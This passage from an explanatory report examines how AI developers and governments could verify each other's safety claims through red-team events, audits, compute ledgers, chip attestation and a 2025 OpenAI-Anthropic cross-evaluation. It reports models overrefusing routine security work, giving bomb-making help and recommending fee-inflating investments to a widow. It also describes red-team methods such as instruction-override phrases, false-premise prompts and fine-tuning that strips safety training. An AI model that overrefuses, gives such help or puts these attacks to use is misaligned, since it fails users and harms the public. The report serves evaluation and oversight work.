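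The first big public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised it, and the White House science office helped design it. Participants attacked models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, connected the event with AI companies' recent promise to let independent experts test their systems.

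Participants each had 50 minutes to choose from 21 topics, try to make a chatbot misbehave, and submit the answers they thought bad enough to earn points. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports 2,244 people and 17,469 conversations. According to ITPro Today, participants made 2,702 submissions, and the share that judges accepted depended heavily on the task.

| What participants tried to get from a chatbot | Submissions that judges accepted |
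|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| False legal information | 45% |
| A claim that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
| An excuse for human rights violations | 20% |

These figures are not failure rates for the chatbots, because participants made fewer than one submission for every six conversations and presumably left out most of their unsuccessful attempts. The event was more useful for showing which methods work. Telling a chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions failed in all 580 attempts, but asking a question with a false premise often succeeded. One participant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot described Qatar's large iron reserves, though Qatar is not a significant producer.

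Judges sometimes disagreed about what counted as a failure. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a participant who got a model to rank doctors above other professions. Some judges took the ranking to mean that some people are worth more than others, while other judges thought it only described a profession's value to society. A claim about how often Birch's model fails this test would depend on who was judging.

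Alder could not have learned much about Birch from the event anyway. The organisers hid the models' names, and the published data did not label them by company. The organisers' summary, in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), adds that a ranking would have been unfair because some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied full products with extra filters. Staff from Google and Cohere, two of the companies tested, helped write the report, which describes its analysis as independent. The companies may have made anonymity a condition of taking part. Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, told CyberScoop that getting the companies there had been hard and that the agreements with them were more constraining than he would have liked.

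The organisers of the 2024 event came closer to testing verifiable claims. They chose a single model, the Open Language Model (OLMo), and wrote documentation for it containing claims they knew it could not meet. Participants earned money by showing where the model fell short. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 people prepared 200 flaw reports in two days and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. Both the claims and the evidence against them were open to inspection, but no company was defending a product it hoped to sell. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also found that people still disagreed about how to do red teaming and what it could achieve.

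Public exercises have since grown. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan held a month-long contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to do specific harmful things. About one in 29 attempts succeeded. Gray Swan again hid the names of the 22 models while the contest ran (Gray Swan, 2025).

Developers also set up a body for sharing methods, as the 2020 report had suggested. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on how companies can put their safety policies into practice. But Alder and Birch could agree on a good way to test a model without either knowing whether the other had run the test.

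### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to have insiders and outsiders red-team their models, to exchange information about risks, to set up bounties, and to protect their model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model. The White House set no penalties and created no way to monitor the companies.

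Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two people separately scored each of the 480 answers, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

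The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, compared with about 41 percent for the other ten companies. The table shows how the results varied by promise.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
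| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Red-team every kind of risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Most did badly on protecting their model weights, and eleven scored zero. The paper's summary gives an average of 17 percent for this promise, but its main text gives 22.9 percent, which does not fit the individual scores it describes.

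A low score might mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept its precautions private, which is understandable for security. High scores can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for helpful steps even when the companies' other actions undermined them. For instance, Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound because their models produced neither. The study also could not show whether companies would have done the same things without making promises.

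A rival could use the scores to compare what companies had disclosed, but the evidence still came from the companies. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough to show that a company had kept them, and that companies report their progress, for example after six months.

The promise to share information was also the closest the companies came to the incident sharing that Brundage and colleagues had proposed. The Partnership on AI's incident collection, called the AI Incident Database, relies on public reports. It can therefore include the failures of Twitter's cropping program, which users noticed, but not a failure that Birch's engineers found in a private test and never disclosed. A well-known company will also tend to have more entries than an equally careful but obscure one, so Alder should not judge Birch by its number of entries.

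In May 2024 sixteen companies made a promise closer to the one Alder wants from Birch. The UK government published it as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish the level at which it considered a risk intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish these levels.

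Outsiders could easily check whether a company had published a policy. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later listed twelve companies with published policies. In December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a published policy, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

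It is much harder to check whether a company would hold back a model that crossed the company's own safety threshold. Birch sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its precautions are sufficient. If Birch never reports that a model crossed the threshold, Alder cannot tell whether the model was safe, the threshold was too high or the tests were too weak.

### What an evaluator can see

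Before the release of GPT-4, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested whether early versions of the model could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and found them ineffective at this. OpenAI disclosed that the evaluators could not fine-tune the model, which means training it further, and did not test the final version. In terms of the 2020 report's assurance cases, the tests gave some evidence about the early versions, but it was an assumption that the results applied to the released product.

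Governments then set up their own testers. The US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models directly. Wang and colleagues credited only these two companies with sharing information with governments. The UK institute, then also called the AI Safety Institute, helped Anthropic test early versions of its safeguards by attacking them. Taxpayers fund such institutes, so they don't depend on fees from the companies. But the companies entered these arrangements voluntarily, and unless an institute publishes its findings, a rival knows only that some testing took place.

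Up to early 2024, outside evaluators of the newest closed models mostly had what computer scientists call black-box access, as far as the public knew. They could send inputs to the model and read its outputs, much as a customer can. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a thorough audit needs more than this. They distinguish several kinds of access:

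- **Grey-box access** shows the auditor some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to different words.
- **White-box access** shows the auditor everything inside the model, including its weights, and also lets the auditor fine-tune it.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers the model's history and surroundings, including training data, source code, documents and the developer's own test results.

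A black-box auditor can prove that a model has a flaw by triggering it, but cannot prove that it has none, because there are too many possible inputs to try. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a forbidden answer. The resulting inputs may look like gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to think of. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, by first working them out on openly available ones.

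Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has only hidden. Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost completely undid this training. If Birch's model refuses to explain how to make a poison, a black-box auditor may conclude that it can't, even if an auditor with fine-tuning access could get the explanation. The hidden ability matters if someone steals the model or Birch lets customers fine-tune it.

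A developer can also prepare for a black-box test. If Birch knows the questions, it can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem. Alder would then learn little from even a strict auditor's approval. An auditor with access to Birch's training data and records might detect such training.

White-box methods can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that flatters users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor could ask it many questions and still miss this. But if no program could predict from the model's internal activity whether a user was liberal or conservative, the model would probably be unable to adjust its answers to the user's politics. They admit that these methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

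*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, but argues that it also has advantages. The auditor observes what the system does in practice, can use the same approach on any model, and poses less risk to the developer's secrets. Birch might refuse a white-box audit to protect those secrets, as countries in Coe and Vaynman's model refuse arms inspections. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

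Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to protect a developer's secrets during an audit. An auditor could run white-box tests remotely on the company's computers without being able to copy the weights. Or the auditor could develop tests on a mock version of the model, and the company could run them on the real one. For the deepest access, auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. They also argue that employees may be a bigger risk to secrets than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to let evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture work inside the company with access like that of employees.

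Alder can interpret an audit result only if the auditor discloses what access Birch granted. A finding of no serious flaws is weak evidence if the auditors had a week of black-box access, and much stronger if they had the weights, the training records and several months.

### Who pays the assessors

Even an auditor with perfect access may not want to report bad news. Many assessors are small organisations, and a single large AI company can account for much of their income. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, also describe less obvious ties. Some assessors used to work for AI companies and may still own shares in them, and others may hope to work for them later.

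Such ties have compromised financial audits. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. The auditors ignored signs of fraud, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions when Enron collapsed. Koivula and Tlaie add that research on financial auditing finds bias in management's favour even where there is no fraud.

But financial auditors also have rules that AI assessors lack. In the United States they must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and follow its standards, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires them to avoid conflicts of interest. A federal agency enforces these rules. Public companies must also have audits, so they cannot avoid a strict auditor by going without one, as an AI company often can with its assessor.

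Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose the assessors and pay them. They estimate that contributing 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI would cost each company about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what large American companies pay for financial audits. Assessors who worked with only one AI company would have to stop working with it after a set period. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems. The arrangement would make a favourable report on Birch more convincing to Alder, since Birch could no longer choose a lenient assessor or threaten to stop paying a strict one.

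Birch could still decide what the assessor was allowed to see, and METR's experience shows that this control makes an assessor dependent on the developer. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest, because another part of its business works with Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools.

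Companies also decide how long a test lasts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI to test the Astra model over five business days before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four. According to a standard that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates for outside evaluations would change this.

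NPR reported that no such laws existed as of September 2026. That month the heads of six large technology companies signed a document at the White House promising, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The promise was again voluntary. SecureBio did at least publish how little time it had been given to assess Astra, so a rival reading the assessment would know to treat it with caution.

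## Checking hardware and computing power, 2020 to 2026

An evaluator who tests the model Birch provides learns nothing about a second model that Birch may be training in another building. Birch could easily hide that model's code and data, but would have more trouble hiding the thousands of chips it needs. In the arms control appendix to the 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues argued that hardware is easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI, at least in principle. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count and track them, and each chip can do only a known number of operations per second. Code, data and trained models are so easy to copy that nobody can control or count them in the same way.

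The appendix was mainly about military AI, especially weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Countries had been discussing a ban on such weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and sceptics often replied that other countries would not hold back even if their own did. Brundage and colleagues thought a broad ban on military AI was unlikely to work because AI has so many uses, but they thought countries might agree to ban particular uses if they could check on each other. Inspectors might monitor a bottleneck in making such weapons, or measure a weapon's range and payload instead of judging its software. Brundage and colleagues called these ideas exploratory and did not know how feasible hardware checks would be.

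### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter in normal use. iPhones with face recognition keep the data about the owner's face in one. An enclave can also hold a secret key, a long random number that Birch never sees even though it owns the chip. This makes remote attestation possible, in which someone far away checks what software a chip is running. In a typical version, it takes four steps:

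1. **Secret key.** The chipmaker stores a secret key in the chip and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signatures, but only the secret key can produce them.
2. **Measurement.** When the chip loads a program, it computes the program's digital fingerprint, or hash.
3. **Signature.** Alder sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number and the fingerprint together, so Birch cannot reuse an old answer.
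4. **Comparison.** Alder checks the signature, then compares the fingerprint with that of the program the two companies agreed on. If Birch has changed a single character, the fingerprints will differ.

If everything matches, Alder has good evidence that a genuine chip is running the agreed program. Alder still doesn't know whether the program is any good, or what Birch's other chips are doing.

An enclave can also let an auditor test a model while both sides keep their secrets. Suppose an auditor wants to test Birch's model with questions that Birch has not seen, and Birch doesn't want to hand over the model. Each can encrypt its secret and send it to an enclave running a program that both have read. The program runs the test and releases only "pass" or "fail". Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried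 this kind of technology, known as Confidential Computing, in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model of arms inspections, such a test reveals very little for each breach it catches, so a developer has less reason to refuse it.

In 2020 one drawback of enclaves was that they slowed computation. Brundage and colleagues cited an experiment in which researchers trained ResNet-32, a small neural network, in an enclave on an ordinary processor. Each pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes instead of 12.3, about 5 percent longer, and the network's final accuracy was 90.8 percent instead of 92.4. But developers were increasingly training large models on specialised AI chips, and adding enclaves to each new chip design would have been expensive. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have since built or announced versions of Confidential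 Computing.

Security is now the bigger obstacle. People with physical access to the hardware have broken secure enclaves, and Birch has that access to every chip in its own buildings.

### A ledger for compute

Attestation covers one chip at a time. Compute accounting is a way to check whether a developer's reported projects explain everything that all its chips could have done. Brundage and colleagues suggested that auditors could use it to discover undeclared projects. The basic sum is

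operations available = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, which is below 100 percent because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose Birch has 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. The ledger could look like this, with invented figures.

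| Entry | Operations, in units of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|
| Available: 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 million | 62.2 |
| Main training run, as Birch reports it | −30.0 |
| Answering customers' questions | −18.0 |
| Smaller experiments | −6.0 |
| Remainder for Birch to explain | 8.2 |

The remainder could be a secret training run, or it could have an innocent explanation. Its size depends heavily on the average utilisation of Birch's chips. At 35 percent, only 54.4 units were available and the remainder almost disappears. At 45 percent, the remainder roughly doubles, to 16 units. Alder can't see the utilisation rate, and a cheating company would want to understate it.

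Baker and colleagues propose checking this number from outside the chips with sensors such as power meters. If Birch were running a secret project, its declared work would seem oddly slow, or its chips would draw more power than that work needs. But sensors give only estimates, so they suit an agreement that can tolerate a small share of unexplained compute. When results are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, and only later consider closer inspections, a temporary pause or partial penalties. This gradual response is important because occasional false alarms badly damaged cooperation in the repeated game between Alder and Birch.

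Alder also has to believe the other entries. Birch could reduce its remainder to zero by claiming that its main training run took 38.2 units instead of 30, and someone would have to check the run itself to catch the false claim.

### Retracing a training run

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model, Shavit (2023) designed a system for checking large training runs. He assumed that a developer would cheat only if it expected to avoid detection, but that it might have help from a government's hackers.

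During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, and each chip holds some of them in memory. Shavit proposes that each chip's built-in software pause the chip at random moments, copy those weights and record a hash of the copy. Birch stores the copy, and the hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the inspectors trust. Birch cannot predict when the chip will pause, so it cannot swap in innocuous weights beforehand.

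Birch would also keep a transcript of every training run, containing the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. When inspectors found a hash on a chip, they would ask for the transcript of the run that produced it. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so they would choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, they would start from the earlier checkpoint, train on the data that Birch declared, and see whether the resulting weights were close to the later one. The match wouldn't be exact, because hardware introduces small variations. To protect Birch's secrets, all of this would happen on a small group of computers that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world.

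Inspectors also have to find a chip that took part in the run, which they can do by sampling. Suppose Birch owns 100,000 chips like the ones in the ledger, and an agreement limits training runs to about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly what Google used for its language model PaLM. A run of that size would occupy 988 chips at full speed for 30 days. If each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 5 percent chance of recording none in that time, so about 938 chips, or 0.94 percent of the total, would hold evidence of the run. If inspectors choose *s* chips at random, the chance that none of them holds evidence is about 0.9906 to the power *s*. That chance falls to 10 percent when *s* is about 245, so inspecting 245 chips a month would give a 90 percent chance of catching the run.

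Snapshots from early in a run don't prove that Birch exceeded the limit, since it could have stopped the run before then. The calculation therefore counts only snapshots taken after the run passed the limit, and the method reliably catches only runs at least twice the limit. The table gives Shavit's figures for the number of chips to inspect each year.

| Limit on a single run, in operations | Developer with 100,000 chips | World with 10 million chips |
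|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they leave evidence on more chips. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could check the world's chips for runs of around 10²⁵ operations, even after several more years of chip production. He assumed a total of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Birch's. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The world may pass 10 million chips quickly. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. With 50 million chips, catching runs of the same size would take about five times as many inspectors.

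The inspectors would usually catch a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. That would be soon enough to sustain restraint in some of the race models, but in others a rival could already have gained too much by then.

Shavit's plan also has problems that more inspectors would not solve. By 2023 companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to locate or upgrade them all. There was no straightforward way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so inspectors would have to exempt some chips. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that Birch let them monitor. After finishing a forbidden model, Birch could also copy its weights without leaving a trace.

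As with safety work, developers are more likely to accept checks that cost them little. Shavit thought they would accept a 1 percent increase in training costs much more readily than a 20 percent increase.

### Proving what a model learned from

A determined developer might cheat by inventing a transcript. Birch, for example, could train a model on forbidden data, such as programs for breaking into computers, and then try to write a transcript that leaves out that data but ends in the same weights. Researchers had already fooled an earlier version of the retracing test. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed some defences.

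One is to stop the developer from choosing the model's random starting weights and the order of its training data. Birch would compute a hash of its whole dataset and use it to generate both. If it later changed even one item in the declared dataset, the order would be completely different and the checkpoints would no longer fit. To cheat, Birch would have to find a false dataset that happened to fit, which Choi and colleagues believe would be extremely hard.

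Another defence relies on a model doing unusually well on text it has just learned from, an advantage that fades as training continues. Inspectors can test the model on a small sample of the data that Birch says it used between two checkpoints to see whether its performance suddenly improves. If it doesn't, Birch probably made up the checkpoint. With a sample of 1 percent of the data, the new tests add about 1.3 percent to the compute of the original training run. Retraining suspicious segments takes additional compute.

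Choi and colleagues tested these methods mainly on a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They then tried to deceive their own tests:

- **Joining two runs.** They presented the beginning of one run and the end of another as a single run. The weights jumped at the join, and the model showed no memory of the data it had supposedly learned from earlier.
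- **Inventing checkpoints.** They calculated a smooth path between two sets of weights, which hid the jump. The invented checkpoints failed the memory test.
- **Leaving data out.** They claimed to have trained on more data than they had. The memory test detected this even when they had skipped only a small part.
- **Adding data.** They secretly added computer code amounting to 5 percent of one segment. The memory test could not detect it, because inspectors would not know which extra data to look for. But the weights moved suspiciously far in that segment, and retraining it confirmed the deception.

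A developer could still escape detection by adding a modest amount of data to only a few segments. This is a serious weakness because, as Casper and colleagues noted, a few harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's safety training. Choi and colleagues also warn that a dishonest developer might combine several tricks or misreport settings to hide a large change in the weights.

The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because the developer cannot commit to the data before it exists. Inspectors have to see Birch's data, weights and code unless both sides use computers they trust. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both limitations, along with the separate problem of proving that a developer did *not* use a particular dataset.

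In principle, cryptography could provide stronger evidence. Birch would compute a proof that it had done the declared training correctly, and Alder could check the proof without repeating the work. Some kinds of proof would also keep the data and weights secret. In 2023, however, Choi and colleagues called such methods impractically slow for training, and Shavit thought they could not yet handle the largest models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists proof of training among the methods that need research and development.

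### Chips that refuse

Shavit's inspectors would discover a forbidden run only after Birch had carried it out. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed device that could stop the run as well as record it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) wrote an overview of the idea, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, for ARIA, a British government research agency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how the device might work. Each powerful AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. This processor could count operations, produce evidence that the chip is following the agreed rules, and prevent the chip from exceeding a limit.

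*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building the device into new chips and adding it to existing ones. A working version would help Alder more than an inspection report would. If neither company's chips could exceed an agreed limit, the temptation of a large head start would matter much less.

But a government or rival with the power to decide what the chips will refuse to do could shut down Birch's business for its own reasons. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. They also note a milder option, in which inspectors could see the permissions that keep the chips running but could not withhold them. In 2025 flexHEGs were still a concept.

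### Six ways to check an agreement

Baker and colleagues studied how rival countries could put such methods together. They considered only very large projects, which use thousands of AI chips for several months, and interviewed 18 experts. Their paper is a working paper that had not gone through formal peer review. They divide the inspectors' task into four parts:

- confirm that the country trained and used its declared models as it claims
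- confirm that those models, and the data and code behind them, meet the agreed rules
- confirm that known data centres are not doing anything else on a large scale
- confirm that the country has no hidden data centres or large hidden stocks of chips

An enclave might help with the first three tasks, but it cannot find data centres that inspectors don't know about. To detect these, inspectors could track chips from manufacture to destruction, checking a random sample along the way. Baker and colleagues describe six approaches, or layers, each of which could in theory cover all four tasks.

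| Layer | What inspectors would use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records from the chips | The chips may have flaws that nobody can repair |
| Network taps | Copies of data that passes between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical measurements | The measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from employees | A small, loyal team may keep a secret |
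| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between answers | Some people may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spying by governments | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

As with red teams, several imperfect layers can be much stronger than one if they fail independently. They would add less if one trick could defeat more than one, for example if a corrupt supplier made both the chips and the sensors.

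The layers also differ in cost. Engineers usually cannot repair a security flaw in a finished chip's hardware, so relying on the chips themselves could mean replacing millions of them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Countries could instead add taps and sensors to the chips they already have. The most accurate version might need a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One sensor for each rack of computers would be simpler but less accurate. Inspectors would also need trusted computers of their own to analyse the results.

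The three layers that depend on people need little new technology. A country could offer rewards for confidential reports and show employees some of their employer's claims so that they could recognise false ones. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement but do not know how effective they would be. They expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until there is much more research and testing.

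*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements between countries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report, groups the agreements into five families and stresses that an ideal scheme would protect both sides' most important secrets. The researchers deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, according to a summary by IAPS, a research institute whose staff contributed to the report. The results are therefore less likely to depend on rivals being unusually cooperative.

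### What nuclear inspectors learned

Several of these proposals draw on nuclear inspection. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, if the operator runs them for longer and arranges them differently. AI chips present a similar problem, since a developer can use the same chips to train a medical model or a model that plans cyberattacks. Countries asked the IAEA to check how they used nuclear technology, and they did not have to give up nuclear power. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, considers the agency's methods one by one as possible models for AI.

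Shavit, and Baker and colleagues, draw practical lessons from this history. Inspectors can concentrate on the points in a dangerous technology's supply chain where there are few producers. In 2023 the world had fewer than two dozen factories able to make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, and cameras could watch key machines there, much as they can at plants that make nuclear fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency does not reveal all its detection methods, so a cheat cannot prepare for every test. Officials from the host country accompany arms inspectors to protect unrelated secrets. Russia has allowed American inspectors to make random visits to its missiles in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

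However, Shavit notes that in arms control the strictest measures may make countries less likely to comply. Computing power also has many more peaceful uses than nuclear material, so inspectors would have to sort through far more legitimate activity. A company that secretly trains a model can copy it onto other computers without anyone noticing, while a country that secretly enriches uranium still has to move and store it.

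### Watching the wires

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way to avoid monitoring each chip. They would place monitoring devices, called secure gateways, on every information-carrying wire between a data centre and the outside world. The gateways compute hashes of all the data that enters or leaves. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and Birch has to keep the data. Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and Birch sends the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work to check whether Birch described it truthfully.

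If Birch misreports one record in a thousand, the chance that 3,200 random checks all miss the false records is 0.999 to the power 3,200, or about 4 percent. Inspectors would catch at least one false record about 96 percent of the time, however much data Birch handles. This assumes that they can recognise a false record, which is difficult because AI systems don't always give exactly the same output twice.

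A cheat could also hide a message in ordinary traffic, such as in the technical labels on each packet of data or in tiny differences in timing. The gateway would rewrite the labels with random numbers that neither side can control, and would even out the timing. Birch may fear that the gateway will leak its secrets. A simple optical device would split the light that carries the hashes to the inspectors, so Birch could confirm that nothing else was leaving. Neither side would need to trust a processor that the other had built.

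Cankaya and colleagues acknowledged that the gateway would not stop Birch from training a secret model, but would make it hard to send the results out over the wires. Guards or cameras would still be needed to prevent anyone from carrying out a hard drive or installing a hidden transmitter, and other inspectors would have to search for undeclared data centres. The team had designed the gateway but not built it. They estimated that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months, plus a smaller amount for parts, though equipping every large data centre would cost more.

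*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a broader gap between what agreements need and what engineers can provide. Most methods that are practical now help with monitoring or administrative enforcement, while counting operations on the chip, proof of training, flexHEGs and attestation reliable enough for governments all need more research. This assessment mainly covers whether the technology works. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which also reviews methods for international agreements, explicitly leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

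These methods would be most useful for checking an agreement to slow down, such as a limit on the compute each developer may use for research. They are less useful for showing that a model is safe. A signed record might prove that Birch used fewer than 10²⁵ operations, but a model below that limit could still help criminals, and one above it might be harmless. An enclave could prove that Birch's model passed an agreed test, but the result is only as informative as the test. Baker and colleagues likewise treat choosing effective rules as a separate problem that better chips would not solve. Alder or someone it trusts has to test Birch's model to find out how it behaves.

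## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on models the other was already selling. Both published their results on August 27. OpenAI (2025) called it the first major exercise of its kind between AI developers, and no rivals are known to have come closer to checking each other directly.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly with reasoning switched on. Each company also tested its own models for comparison. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the results describe what the companies sold in mid-2025.

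### What each company could see

Each company tested the other's models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model. ChatGPT and the Claude apps can add instructions and filters that the API lacks. Each company also relaxed some of its API's filters so they would not block the other's tests. The results therefore concern the models themselves, and a criminal using ChatGPT might have encountered a filter that Anthropic never tested.

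Both companies had black-box access, but what they could see differed slightly. OpenAI could read Claude's written reasoning and published passages from it. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because its tools did not work well with that model's API. The companies exchanged results before publishing them, to reduce the risk of a serious misunderstanding.

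### Anthropic's findings

Bowman and colleagues studied what a model would do given an opportunity to cause harm. They did not try to estimate how often such opportunities arise. Their main tool was a version of Claude Opus 4 that invented situations and played the user in long conversations with the model under test. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, almost always without information about which model it was judging. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

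In the misuse tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with making bombs, planning terrorist attacks and shopping for nuclear materials on the dark web when their standing instructions encouraged them to comply. A simple request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, and o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were even more cautious. GPT-4.1 also recommended risky investments for a 68-year-old widow who needed a steady income, because those investments would roughly triple the fees she paid.

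Caution can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests. In these extreme scenarios, o3 clearly did so in about 4 percent of conversations, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4. In one of those conversations, o3 would not help with routine computer security work.

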